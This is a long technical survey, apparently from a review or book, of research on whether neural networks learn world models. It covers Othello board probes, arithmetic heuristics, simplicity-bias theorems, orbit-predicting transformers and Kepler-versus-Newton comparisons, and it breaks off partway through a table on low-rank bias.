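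Better probe scores cannot answer this objection. *More than Correlation* (2023) found that probes, including ones trained on geographical distance, could also recover locations from two other language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) returned to Gurnee and Tegmark's data with a probe that can follow curved patterns of activity, and found such patterns for both time and space in the smallest Llama 2 model. These results add detail about how a model encodes places and dates, but the model might still not use what it encodes.

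The Othello edits pass a test very close to Davis's. Li and colleagues put a disc in the wrong state inside the network, and the predicted moves changed exactly as the false board implied. Their work and Nanda and colleagues' simpler edits came before Marcus's reply, but both answer his general point that a network trained on sequences might only correlate with the world. The evidence for Llama 2 is much weaker. Editing the time unit shows that the model uses some information about dates, but not that it uses a map to work out distances.

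Marcus also claimed more broadly that systems built on correlations do not yield models flexible enough for reliable inference on new questions. Newer AI systems, such as GPT-6 Astra with its high score on *CausalDS*, have made this hard to defend as a claim about behaviour. But that test doesn't measure what happens inside a system, so it can't show whether the answers came from anything like a map or a simulator.

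### A board made of many small rules

A network might use an internal representation of the board without learning the rules of Othello in any compact form. A person follows a game by updating the board after every move. Nanda and colleagues point out that the transformer can't work this way, because a game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers to calculate each position.

Researchers who traced the calculation found what looked like a large collection of local rules of thumb. One unit follows roughly this rule: if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. It is sometimes wrong, for instance when the disc on B4 isn't the opponent's, and later layers then correct the mistake.

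Other units detect arrangements of discs that make one particular move legal. Othello has 1,036 such arrangements, and units in just three layers detected about three quarters of them almost without error. Others respond mainly to the number of moves played, which helps because edge squares are rarely legal early in the game. The researchers could not rule out that the network also uses a single compact method, but thought it probably uses only these rules.

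Nanda and colleagues had already found signs that the network has more than one way to work out the legal moves. From about the middle of the game, it often had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the probe could read the full board correctly. With few empty squares left, simpler cues may be enough. But the network still used its representation of the board late in the game, since edits to it at that stage cut the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

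These findings are compatible with the editing results. The network can use many small rules to compute the state of the board and many others to choose moves from it. In that case, it represents the states of the game but stores the game's rules in pieces, with separate versions for different parts of the board. This partly supports the critics' claim that networks contain many unconnected regularities and no theory, though the shared representation of the board does connect them.

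Larger models show something similar when they do arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They used activation patching to find the units that mattered, then checked which numbers made each unit active. In Llama3-8B, 91 percent of the 3,200 most important units for each operation fitted a recognisable pattern. For example, one unit is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it makes answers in that range more likely.

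Rough rules like this can combine to give an exact answer. For example, one unit might favour results from 150 to 180, another numbers ending in 8, and a third numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, the right answer, satisfies all three, so no unit has to do the subtraction.

Nikankin and colleagues tested whether the model depended on these units by switching off all the units of one type at a time. Accuracy on the problems covered by that type fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95 percent, and usually fell less on other problems. On average, more units applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, so its errors did not come from having too few applicable units. Together, though, those units gave the right answer slightly less support.

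The researchers chose which kinds of pattern to look for, so they might have missed a method unfamiliar to people. The models also read several digits as one token, which makes ordinary column arithmetic difficult. A model that reads each digit separately might learn a different method.

Networks sometimes use more than rules about the present position. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, internally represents the best moves later in a line of play. In some positions, its choice of move depends heavily on that information. But Leela receives the board as input, so this result concerns planning and doesn't show that a network can reconstruct a board from a list of moves.

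Even a complete and tidy world model might lack the theory that critics want. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) borrows Douglas Hofstadter's example of a computer made of falling dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. When the number is 641, one particular domino never falls. A model that tracks every domino could predict this and offer the explanation that no neighbouring domino hit it, but would leave out the best explanation, which is that 641 is prime. Gupta and Pruthi claim that tracking states is not enough to show that networks grasp such explanations, not that networks are unable to grasp them.

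### When simplicity recovers hidden variables

The training data did not require the Othello network to represent discs, so some preference must have led it to that solution. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) prove in *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* that a preference for simple functions can be enough to recover hidden variables if the learner has many tasks and simple tasks are common.

The setting is Boolean, so every quantity is a string of bits, each written as +1 or −1. A few hidden bits determine a longer string of observed bits. The rule can be very complicated, but two different hidden strings never produce the same observed string. The learner receives the observed bits and has to compute a different function of them for each task. It can first convert them into a shorter representation, then compute every answer from that.

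Zhang and colleagues measure a function's complexity by its degree. Any function of such bits can be written in exactly one way as a sum of products. For example, the larger of two bits *a* and *b* is

max(*a*, *b*) = ½ + ½*a* + ½*b* − ½*ab*.

The degree is the number of bits in the longest product, which is 2 in this case.

Suppose the hidden bits are *a* and *b*. One representation stores them as they are. Another stores *u* = *a* and *v* = *ab*, which contains the same information because *b* = *uv*. Three simple tasks have these degrees:

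| Task | Degree using *a* and *b* | Degree using *u* and *v* |
|---|---|---|
| Report *a* | 1 | 1 |
| Report *b* | 1 | 2 |
| Report *ab* | 2 | 1 |

If the three tasks are equally common, the average degree is 1.33 for both representations, so a preference for low degree does not favour either one. Zhang and colleagues prove that such ties are general when every possible task is equally likely. But if the learner has to report *a* and *b* each twice as often as *ab*, the average is 1.2 for the true bits and 1.4 for the alternative, so a learner that minimises degree will recover *a* and *b*.

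The main theorem extends this to any number of hidden bits. Each task is generated by picking a maximum degree at random, with some chance of every possible value, and then picking at random from all tasks up to that degree in the hidden bits. As the number of tasks grows without limit, the representation with the lowest average degree contains exactly the hidden bits, up to order and sign.

A preference for simplicity can favor learning a representation only when there are several tasks. For a single task, computing the answer through a representation never has a lower total degree than computing it directly. With many tasks, the representation adds to the total only once but lowers the degree of each task that it makes easier. Zhang and colleagues suggest that predicting the next token of varied text amounts to many tasks, which may be why language models learn useful representations.

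The theorem also needs some tasks, however rare, whose answer is a single hidden bit. Without them, it can fail because, with three hidden bits *z*₁, *z*₂ and *z*₃, a representation that stores *z*₁, *z*₁*z*₂ and *z*₁*z*₃ can be just as simple on average as the true one. The Othello network's coding has this form if *z*₁ represents whose turn it is and *z*₂ and *z*₃ represent the colours of two discs. The products then represent whether each disc belongs to the player about to move. Zhang and colleagues expect such ties to be rare when there are more variables.

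The hidden variables in this theorem are the ones that make the common tasks simple, which might not be the ones people would choose. Whether a move is legal in Othello depends on which discs belong to the player, so "mine" and "yours" make the task simpler than "black" and "white". This fits what Nanda and colleagues found, but the theorem doesn't strictly apply to Othello, because different sequences of moves can lead to the same board.

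The theorem assumes that the learner finds the simplest solution and has a representation of the right size, but real training guarantees neither. The theorem also shows only that the learner recovers the variables, not that it learns how they affect one another. For example, recovering the two coins X and Y from their observed data would not show which coin caused the other.

The result also depends on the network's architecture, because a function that is simple when written as a sum of products may be hard to build from a particular network's units. Zhang and colleagues prove that the learner still recovers the hidden bits if its own measure of simplicity preserves the degree of every product. Otherwise, it can learn complicated mixtures of the hidden bits.

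Networks trained to learn polynomial curves illustrate the problem. Those made of standard units, which turn negative values into zero, fitted quadratic and cubic curves between −1 and 1 but went wrong beyond that range. When the researchers replaced half the units with ones that either square their input or pass it on unchanged, the networks extrapolated much better. They made a similar change to a transformer that predicts the paths of falling and colliding balls. Both versions fitted the training data almost perfectly, but the changed one made smaller errors on balls that were larger and faster than those in training.

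## Does a network that predicts orbits learn gravity?

Planetary orbits test prediction against theory more sharply than board games do, because two good theories describe the same data. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Later in the century, Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force that acts between any two bodies,

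*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Kepler's ellipses predict a planet's position very accurately. Newton's law yields the same ellipses, and it also covers tides, moons and cannonballs. A network that predicts orbits well might have learned either theory, or neither.

### Ten million solar systems

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. Each system had one star and up to ten planets. The network's only input was a list of positions, a week apart in half the systems and six months apart in the rest, and it learned to predict the next one. To turn positions into tokens, the researchers divided each axis, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU), into 7,000 bins. One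 AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

The network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on systems it had never seen. Its mean squared error when predicting one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that always repeats the last position.

### Testing what a network carries over

A scientist with the right theory can learn something new from a few examples. Vafa and colleagues therefore tested how the network learns new tasks, using a procedure they call an inductive bias probe. Unlike an ordinary probe, this one retrains the network:

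1. Choose a world model that assigns a state to every input. In Othello, for example, the state after a list of moves is the board.
2. Make up a small dataset in which the answer depends only on the state, for instance by giving each board a 0 or a 1 at random.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on this dataset, which means training it further from its existing weights.
4. Record the copy's answers on new inputs.
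5. Repeat with many made-up datasets, and see which inputs tend to get the same answer.

A network respects state if it gives the same answer to two inputs that share a state. It distinguishes state if it typically gives different answers to inputs in different states. Let *m* be the fine-tuned copy and φ(*x*) the state of input *x*. The two scores are

respecting = P( *m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) | φ(*x*) = φ(*x*′) ),

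distinguishing = 1 − P( *m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) | φ(*x*) ≠ φ(*x*′) ),

averaged over the made-up datasets. A copy that answers 1 to everything respects state perfectly but never distinguishes it, so both scores matter. The researchers rescale them so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

For orbits, the state consists of six numbers: two for the planet's position relative to the star, two for its relative velocity, and the two masses. Vafa and colleagues made 100 datasets of 100 examples each, in which every answer was a weighted sum of the six numbers. Such answers vary continuously, so the team measured how close the answers for two orbits were, and compared the result with that of an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state. The network did badly, because its copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in very similar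 states.

### Five laws of gravity

The team also fine-tuned the network to predict force. They gave it 1 percent of the true forces on the planets of our solar system and had it predict the rest. Its predictions were poor, although an oracle that looked up the two most similar true states did well.

To find out what law the network was following, they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in 9,000 simulated systems. They then used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers. Five samples of the network's predictions produced five formulas:

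| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / *m*₁)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(*m*₂))) |

Three of them leave out distance altogether. The same search applied to the oracle's predictions found Newton's law all five times.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. However, one fine-tuned network made all the predictions, and the samples came at random from a single test set. If a network's predictions follow no short formula, the search will return whichever formula happens to fit each sample best. The table is therefore strong evidence that the predictions did not follow Newton's law, but it gives little support to the claim that the network contained five other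 laws.

The oracle also had an advantage over the network because it received both masses. The positions gave the network almost no information about *m*₁, since a planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, just as heavy and light stones fall equally fast. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two true force values from each test system in the training data. They also trained a new network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions reveal both. This time the search returned *m*₁ / exp(*r*), which is still wrong.

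Three language models since replaced by much stronger ones, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly failed a similar test. Each received a planet's positions and ten values of the force on it, and had to fill in the missing values without being told that they were forces. These models had surely read Newton's law many times, so failing such a test shows only that a model did not apply the law, which it may still have learned.

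### Corridors and boards

Vafa and colleagues ran the inductive bias probe on two simpler worlds. In one, a walker moves left, moves right or stays put in a corridor with up to five positions, and the state is the walker's position. The other is Othello. They tested transformers, which can look back at every earlier token, and four kinds of network that carry a running summary forward instead. These are the scores after training, with five positions in the corridor:

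| Network | Corridor: respects | Corridor: distinguishes | Othello: respects | Othello: distinguishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

All five almost always predicted legal moves, with a success rate of 100 percent in the corridor and at least 99 percent in Othello.

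In Othello, fine-tuned copies were more likely to confuse two boards if both allowed the same next moves. The transformer's score for distinguishing such pairs was 0.46, compared with 0.63 for boards that allowed different moves. Predicting legal moves requires no more than a board that allows the right ones. When the researchers fine-tuned a Mamba network to reconstruct the whole board, it often got discs wrong, but the reconstructed board frequently allowed exactly the right moves.

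This does not contradict the earlier editing experiments, in which changing a disc inside a network changed its predicted moves. A network can use a board to choose moves without building on that board when it learns something else. Training on Othello did help with some new tasks. The pre-trained transformer correctly identified which colour had more discs 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for one that started from random weights. Despite its middling scores on the probe, the pre-trained transformer learned about the board much faster than a new network could.

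### Positions as unrelated words

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure on orbits partly to how Vafa's team coded positions. The transformer represents each token, here a position bin, by a list of 768 numbers that start out random. So at first, bins 3,500 and 3,501 are no more alike than bins 1 and 7,000, and the network has to learn from the data which bins are neighbours.

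The network had only partly learned an accurate map of space. A linear probe recovered a bin's true coordinate from the network's list of numbers for that bin with an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Gravity depends on distance, and Liu and colleagues argue that a network without an accurate map can't calculate distances reliably.

They studied the problem further by training small networks on simple waves. The shortfall in the map's quality followed the formula

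1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × *V*^1.33 / *D*^1.15,

where *V* is the number of bins and *D* the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins makes the shortfall about 2.5 times as large, while doubling the data makes it about 2.2 times smaller. A finer ruler therefore needs more than its share of extra data.

The alternative is to feed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa's team had tried this and found it worked less well. According to Liu and colleagues, this is because a network forecasting many steps ahead uses each prediction as input for the next, so small errors build up until the planet falls into the Sun or flies away. They added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to cope with imperfect input. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates worked better than tokens at every dataset size they tried.

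### Two steps or a hundred

Even then, the network's activity fitted Kepler better than Newton. What changed this was the length of its memory. Liu and colleagues trained linear probes to read the force on the planet, and also the size and orientation of its ellipse:

| Positions the network can see | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

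Basic mechanics explains why two positions are enough. If Δ*t* is the time between observations and *M* the mass of the star, then for short steps

next position ≈ 2 × current − previous − (Δ*t*)² *GM* **r** / |**r**|³,

where **r** is the planet's current position relative to the star. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the star. In these simulations *GM* was always 1. A network that sees only two positions must therefore calculate the last term, or something equivalent, to predict well. It would be surprising if a probe could not find the force there.

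A network that sees 100 positions can fit an ellipse through them and continue along it. This method is less sensitive to noise, and the networks with longer memories made better long-range predictions. A developer who chose between the two methods by accuracy would keep Kepler's method of fitting an ellipse.

Fixing *GM* also limits how much of Newton's law of gravity the short-memory network could learn. It learned how strongly one star pulls at each distance, but nothing about how the pull depends on mass. In the original data, the stars' masses varied tenfold. To infer the mass, the network would need at least three positions, because two give only the planet's position and velocity, and a planet with the same position and velocity would curve more sharply around a heavier star.

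Three observations might not have been enough in practice. Over one week, the Sun's pull shifts the Earth about 0.0145 AU from the straight-line prediction, and each bin in the original coding was 0.0143 AU wide. The Sun shifts Jupiter only about a twenty-seventh as far, so rounding would hide the shift. When observations are six months apart, the Earth goes halfway round its orbit between them, so the short-step formula is useless. The original network had to rely on long histories, and the later experiments found ellipses when networks used such histories.

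### Readable but perhaps unused

Liu and colleagues did not alter the network's activity to check whether it used the force or the ellipse, and they did not rerun the inductive bias probe. The first check matters because a probe can read a quantity from a network whose predictions don't detectably depend on it. In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) trained networks to predict the next state of various physical systems, then overwrote the part of the activity that encoded a conserved quantity, which stays constant as the system moves. In a network that predicted a pendulum, a probe could read the energy perfectly, but replacing it with the energy from another case left the predictions essentially unchanged. For a planet under inverse-square gravity, a probe could read the energy with an R² of 0.80, and again the predictions did not detectably depend on it.

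For a given star, a planet's energy determines the length of its ellipse, so this is directly relevant to the evidence for Kepler, but it is not decisive. The pendulum and planet networks received the complete current state, so they did not need a constant. A network working from a noisy history might well use one. Liao and Cao also overwrote only one direction at a time, which would miss the effect of any duplicates.

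The scores of 0.9 in the table need the same caution, since they may not mean that each network had learned most of the other theory. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (Bao, 2026) reports that in six untrained networks given videos of a pendulum, some combinations of activity had correlations with energy of up to 0.91. Training did add something, because holding the corresponding quantity constant in three trained networks cut the error of their 50-step forecasts by about 3 percent, whereas random constraints usually made the forecasts worse.

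### Did fine-tuning erase the force?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues reran the force test in *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026). They trained a transformer of the original size on orbits, then applied a linear probe without changing the network. At a late layer, the probe's readings correlated at 0.91 with the true force across 50 test sets. After full fine-tuning on force, the network's own predictions correlated at only 0.05.

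They argue that fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to measure. Every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, so the network could fit the examples without much of what it had learned from more varied systems. If they are right, later layers had largely corrected the poor map in the first layer.

The law they recovered is less convincing. Their preferred formula adds a sine term to 0.1/*r*², and a simpler candidate, 1/(1/*r* + 1.16), makes the force grow with distance. Part of the original criticism also still holds. If fine-tuning a network to predict force erases its information about force, that information was not helping it learn the new task.

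Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, used an easier test by measuring the direction of the predicted force. The force on a planet points straight at its star, so a network can compute the direction from the positions it already receives, without the masses or a law of gravity. They fine-tuned each network on 25 known forces per orbit. For a standard transformer, the average cosine of the angle between the predicted and true directions was 0.337, equivalent to a constant error of about 70 degrees. Measuring positions from the star and adding a training objective about how the network's representation changes over time raised the average to 0.544, equivalent to about 57 degrees.

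A network that can't identify the direction to the star has a more basic problem than failing to learn Newton's law. This makes the original force results harder to interpret as evidence about whether the network learned the theory, though the new networks had trained on far fewer orbits, and the better score came from a single pre-training run. The network that forecast ordinary orbits most accurately was not the one that learned force directions best.

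None of these groups repeated the test with 100 made-up datasets, so they have not directly challenged the original finding that the network does not generalise according to Newton's state variables.

### What could have favoured Newton?

Suppose the network had been an ideal learner that always chose the shortest description of its data. It would still have had little reason to choose Newton. Vafa and colleagues left out the pull between planets, which is small, so every planet followed a perfect ellipse. They generated the paths by solving Kepler's equation,

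*A* = *E* − *e* sin *E*,

where *e* measures how elongated the ellipse is, *A* is an angle that grows steadily with time, and *E* is an angle that gives the planet's place on the ellipse. A program can produce all the training data this way without ever calculating a force.

Both theories need only five numbers to describe one orbit. Kepler's uses the ellipse's size, elongation and orientation, the planet's starting point and its period. Newton's uses two numbers for position, two for velocity and one for the strength of the star's pull. When observations are six months apart, Kepler's method has the advantage that it can jump to any date in one calculation, while a simulation based on forces has to take many small steps.

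Liu and colleagues call the network that fits ellipses a curve-fitter, in contrast to a physicist, which understates Kepler's achievement. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats the ellipse as a real gain in understanding, because it replaced the astronomer Tycho Brahe's tables of positions with a compact geometric model from which people could derive them. In its thought experiment, Kepler's emperor receives a mechanical neural network. One version draws smooth curves through a planet's recorded longitude and latitude. Another contains a model of planets going round the Sun, but only because its inventor built in some of Kepler's assumptions. If the long-memory transformer uses an ellipse, it has found a compact model of this kind without anyone specifying the geometry.

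Newton's law describes motion better than Kepler's ellipses when orbits are no longer elliptical. Planets pull one another off their ellipses, and astronomers found Neptune in 1846 from the resulting irregularities in the path of Uranus. A spacecraft also leaves its ellipse when it fires its engine, as does a planet when its star suddenly loses mass. Newton's law covers all these cases, while Kepler's ellipses need a separate correction for each. The extra experiment with two bodies of similar mass did not test such a case, because two isolated bodies still trace ellipses around their common centre of mass.

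Richer data might not be enough. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and Ahn (2025) point out that transformers have no inherent incentive to compress the past into a state that changes by consistent rules. To address this, they train the network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token.

A two-step memory imposes compression more bluntly, by discarding all but the last two steps. This gives the network part of the answer, that the next position depends only on the present position and velocity. That is a substantial claim about nature, and people know to choose two steps because they already know Newtonian mechanics. The network still had to learn the inverse-square law from the orbits.

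### A network with laws of motion built in

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) gave their network much more of the answer in advance and recovered more of the theory. They used 30 years of NASA data on the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. Their graph network treats each body as a point and each pair as a link. One small neural network, shared by all 465 links, takes the displacement between two bodies and an adjustable number for each body, and returns a vector.

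The design then applies Newton's second and third laws of motion. The vector acts on the two bodies in opposite directions, and each body's acceleration is the sum of its vectors divided by its adjustable number. The vector therefore has to serve as a force and the number as a mass. Training adjusted both to match the observed accelerations, which are closer to forces than the positions in Vafa's data.

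The design does not specify how force depends on distance. When Lemos and colleagues ran symbolic regression on the shared network, the best formula was Newton's law of gravitation. They then refitted the masses using that formula and got values very close to the true ones, even though the only mass they had supplied was the Sun's, which served as the unit.

These data favored Newton's law in a way that the simulated systems did not. A moon responds to both its planet and the Sun, and a single rule for every pair of bodies is much shorter than a separate description of each path. The search for a formula also explicitly rewarded brevity by weighing each gain in accuracy against the extra terms it required. The resulting formula predicted the orbits more accurately than the neural network it came from, which Lemos and colleagues attribute to the search's strong bias toward simplicity.

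## Do networks favour simple functions without being told to?

Basic network training does not explicitly reward brevity, unlike the search that recovered Newton's law from Lemos and colleagues' network. A network with more weights than training examples could fit its data with a simple rule or a very complicated one, and the loss would be the same.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that networks are flexible enough to fit random labels. They gave a random label to every training picture in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, so a network could only memorize which label went with which picture. A standard image network with 1.65 million weights fitted every training label, but it got 9.78 percent of new pictures right, about what guessing would give. Trained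 on the true labels with the same settings, the network also fitted every training picture, but it got 85.75 percent of new pictures right.

Networks could even fit pictures of pure noise. On ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 categories, a network learned 95.2 percent of about a million random labels, although nobody had adjusted its settings for the task.

A network that can memorise anything could also fit the true labels of its training pictures and still fail on new pictures. Training it on those labels together with wrong labels for the test pictures would produce such a network. Ordinary training hardly ever produces one, and the loss on the training pictures doesn't explain why.

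Developers often add aids to discourage memorising. They may crop the pictures at random, or use weight decay, which keeps weights small by penalising large ones or shrinking them all a little at each step. Zhang and colleagues switched these aids on and off:

| Labels | Random crops | Weight decay | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | yes | yes | 100% | 89.05% |
| True | yes | no | 100% | 89.31% |
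| True | no | yes | 100% | 86.03% |
| True | no | no | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | no | no | 100% | 9.78% |

Cropping added about three points, and weight decay changed the result by less than 0.3 points either way. Most networks could still memorise random labels with weight decay on, though AlexNet, an older design, could not. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such aids are "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for good performance on new data.

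### What could reward simplicity?

Whether training rewards simplicity depends on what counts as a reward. The clearest case is when a developer adds a penalty to the loss that grows with some measure of complexity, so that training gives up a little accuracy for a simpler result. Weight decay penalises large weights, which rewards simplicity only if networks with smaller weights tend to compute simpler functions.

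The network's design and starting weights can also favour simple functions. Before training, a network with random weights computes some function. If most settings of the weights give simple functions, training is more likely to end at a simple one.

Gradient descent can also favour some solutions over others that fit equally well. Suppose a model's output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and its only training example has both inputs equal to 1 and a target of 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 will fit, such as 1 and 1, or 5 and −3. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent changes them by the same amount at every step and arrives at 1 and 1. This solution has the smallest sum of squared weights, even though the loss has no term for the size of the weights. Zhang and colleagues point out that the same holds for linear models in general.

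Finally, accurate prediction is a kind of compression. If a sender and a receiver have the same language model, the sender can transmit the next token in about −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the model gave it. Apart from the unit, this length is the loss in ordinary training, so any regularity the network learns shortens the message.

But this message leaves out the network, which the receiver already has. If the network has memorised its training data, the message needs almost no bits, because the weights already contain the data. Training for accuracy therefore rewards a short description of the data given the network, but does not penalise a complicated function. Of these four influences, only the penalty explicitly rewards simplicity.

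### Functions from random weights

Every learner needs some preference beyond fitting the data. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the example of an unknown function that takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a whole number in the same range. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Most people would guess that it returns 0 for 0. But 19¹⁶ functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the three examples, and exactly one in nineteen of them returns 0 for 0, the same share as for any other output. A learner that treated all these functions equally would therefore have learned nothing about the output for 0.

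In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied which functions of seven yes-or-no inputs neural networks tend to compute before any training. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, and a function gives a yes or a no for each, so it can be written as a string of 128 bits. There are 2¹²⁸ such functions, about 3 × 10³⁸, and a uniform draw would give each one a chance of about 3 in 10³⁹.

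The researchers filled a network with random weights, noted which function it computed, and repeated this up to ten billion times. The network had two hidden layers of 40 units and could express almost all of the functions. Uniform draws would almost certainly never have produced the same function twice. The network produced some functions again and again. Ranked from the most common down, their probabilities closely followed

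P(*r*) = 1 / (*r* × 128 ln 2),

where *r* is the rank. By this formula, the most common function turns up about once in 89 draws. If the formula holds for the whole list, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, although ten billion draws can check only the top of it.

The common functions were simple. As a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, which nobody can compute in general, the researchers used a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which shortens a string by finding repeated patterns. Every function with a high probability had a low score. The results fit a bound from earlier work on maps from inputs to outputs:

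P(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*aK*(*f*) + *b*),

where *K*(*f*) is the approximate description length of the function, and *a* and *b* depend on the network but not on *f*. If *a* is 1, each extra bit of description halves the highest probability a function can have, and thirty extra bits lower it about a billion times.

Random computer programs offer an analogy for how such a bias might arise. If someone feeds random bits to a computer, a given program of *K* bits comes up at the start with probability 2^−*K*, whatever bits follow, so shorter programs are more likely. In a network, a simple function may similarly constrain only some of the weights and leave the rest free. The analogy doesn't prove that networks have a bias, and neither does the mathematics behind the bound, which shows only what form a bias would take. The evidence for one comes from the random draws.

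Valle Pérez and colleagues found a similar pattern when they labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures using a larger image network at random weight settings. They also trained their small network on part of each function and tested it on the rest. The network did well on simple functions and badly on complex ones.

### Weakening the bias

These results show an association between simplicity bias and good performance, but some other property of the networks might explain the performance. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) therefore changed the bias and observed what happened.

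They again used functions of seven yes-or-no inputs, with ten-layer networks of "tanh" units, which squash their summed input into the range from −1 to 1. In these networks, a wider spread of random weights (σ) weakens the preference for simple functions. The researchers trained networks with σ = 1 and σ = 8 on 64 of the 128 input combinations until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the other 64 combinations.

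On simple targets, the networks with σ = 1 made far fewer errors than those with σ = 8. They usually learned a function somewhat simpler than the target, while the networks with σ = 8 learned a more complex one. The σ = 1 networks' advantage shrank as the targets became more complex, and all the learners did badly on very complex targets.

Even with σ = 8, the networks had a surprisingly strong bias towards simple functions. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but this was not enough to offset the much larger number of complex functions. The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of description length, so there are about 2^*K* functions of complexity *K*. If each has a probability of about 2^−*K*, the two factors cancel, and the network is about equally likely to produce a function of any given complexity. Mingard and colleagues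 found roughly this for σ = 1.

Suppose instead that the probability falls only as 2^(−0.8*K*). The functions of complexity *K* then have a combined probability proportional to 2^(0.2*K*). Any one function of complexity 20 is still vastly more likely than any one of complexity 100, but the functions of complexity 100 are together 2¹⁶, or about 65,000, times as likely as those of complexity 20. Such a network would usually learn a complicated function that happens to fit the data.

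The team also discarded every trained function above a chosen limit of complexity. All the learners did best when the limit equalled the target's complexity. Raising the limit further made the unbiased learner steadily worse but hardly affected the networks with σ = 1, which seldom learned the more complex functions it allowed.

Large starting weights might do harm in other ways, for instance by making gradient descent work badly. Mingard and colleagues have a good answer to this. They estimated how often training on *m* examples would lead to each function *f* from

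P(*f*) × (1 − ε(*f*))^*m*,

where P(*f*) is the function's probability under random weights and ε(*f*) is the share of inputs it gets wrong. The second factor is the chance that the function fits all *m* examples. Grouped by complexity, these estimates matched the results of real training closely, for both values of σ. They use no information about gradient descent, so in this setting training behaves much like drawing random weights until some fit.

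With photographs and handwritten digits, networks also made more errors as σ grew, and random weights produced more complex labellings. The researchers could not calculate the full prediction for such large problems. They claim to explain why big networks generalise at all, but not why some generalise better than others. They think much of the recent progress in language models probably comes from preferences that gradient descent adds.

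### Fewer independent directions

One preference that researchers have studied in deep networks is for low rank. The weights between two layers of 1,000 units form a table with a million entries. If every row is a multiple of a single row, the table has rank 1, and about 2,000 numbers are enough to describe it. A table of rank 10 mixes ten independent patterns and takes about 20,000 numbers, so a lower rank means a shorter description. "Effective rank" is a softer count that gives little weight to patterns the network barely uses.

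Huh (2024), in *Parsimonious Principles of Deep Neural Networks*, measured the effective rank of networks' representations and reported that networks are inherently biased towards simple relationships in the data. To explain this, *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) describes a conjecture by Huh and colleagues that functions with low-rank representations take up more of the space of possible weights as networks get deeper. This is plausible because a product of matrices can never have a higher rank than any of the matrices multiplied, so one narrow layer in a stack of linear layers limits the rank of the whole stack.

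Weight decay strengthens the effect in deep networks, as *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* (2024) explains using a simplified network that is linear up to its last layer. To make a signal *s* times as strong over *L* layers, the cheapest way is for each layer to multiply it by *s*^(1/*L*), which costs *L* × *s*^(2/*L*) in squared weights. Compare strengthening one direction fourfold with strengthening two directions twofold:

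| Layers | One direction, fourfold | Two directions, twofold each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
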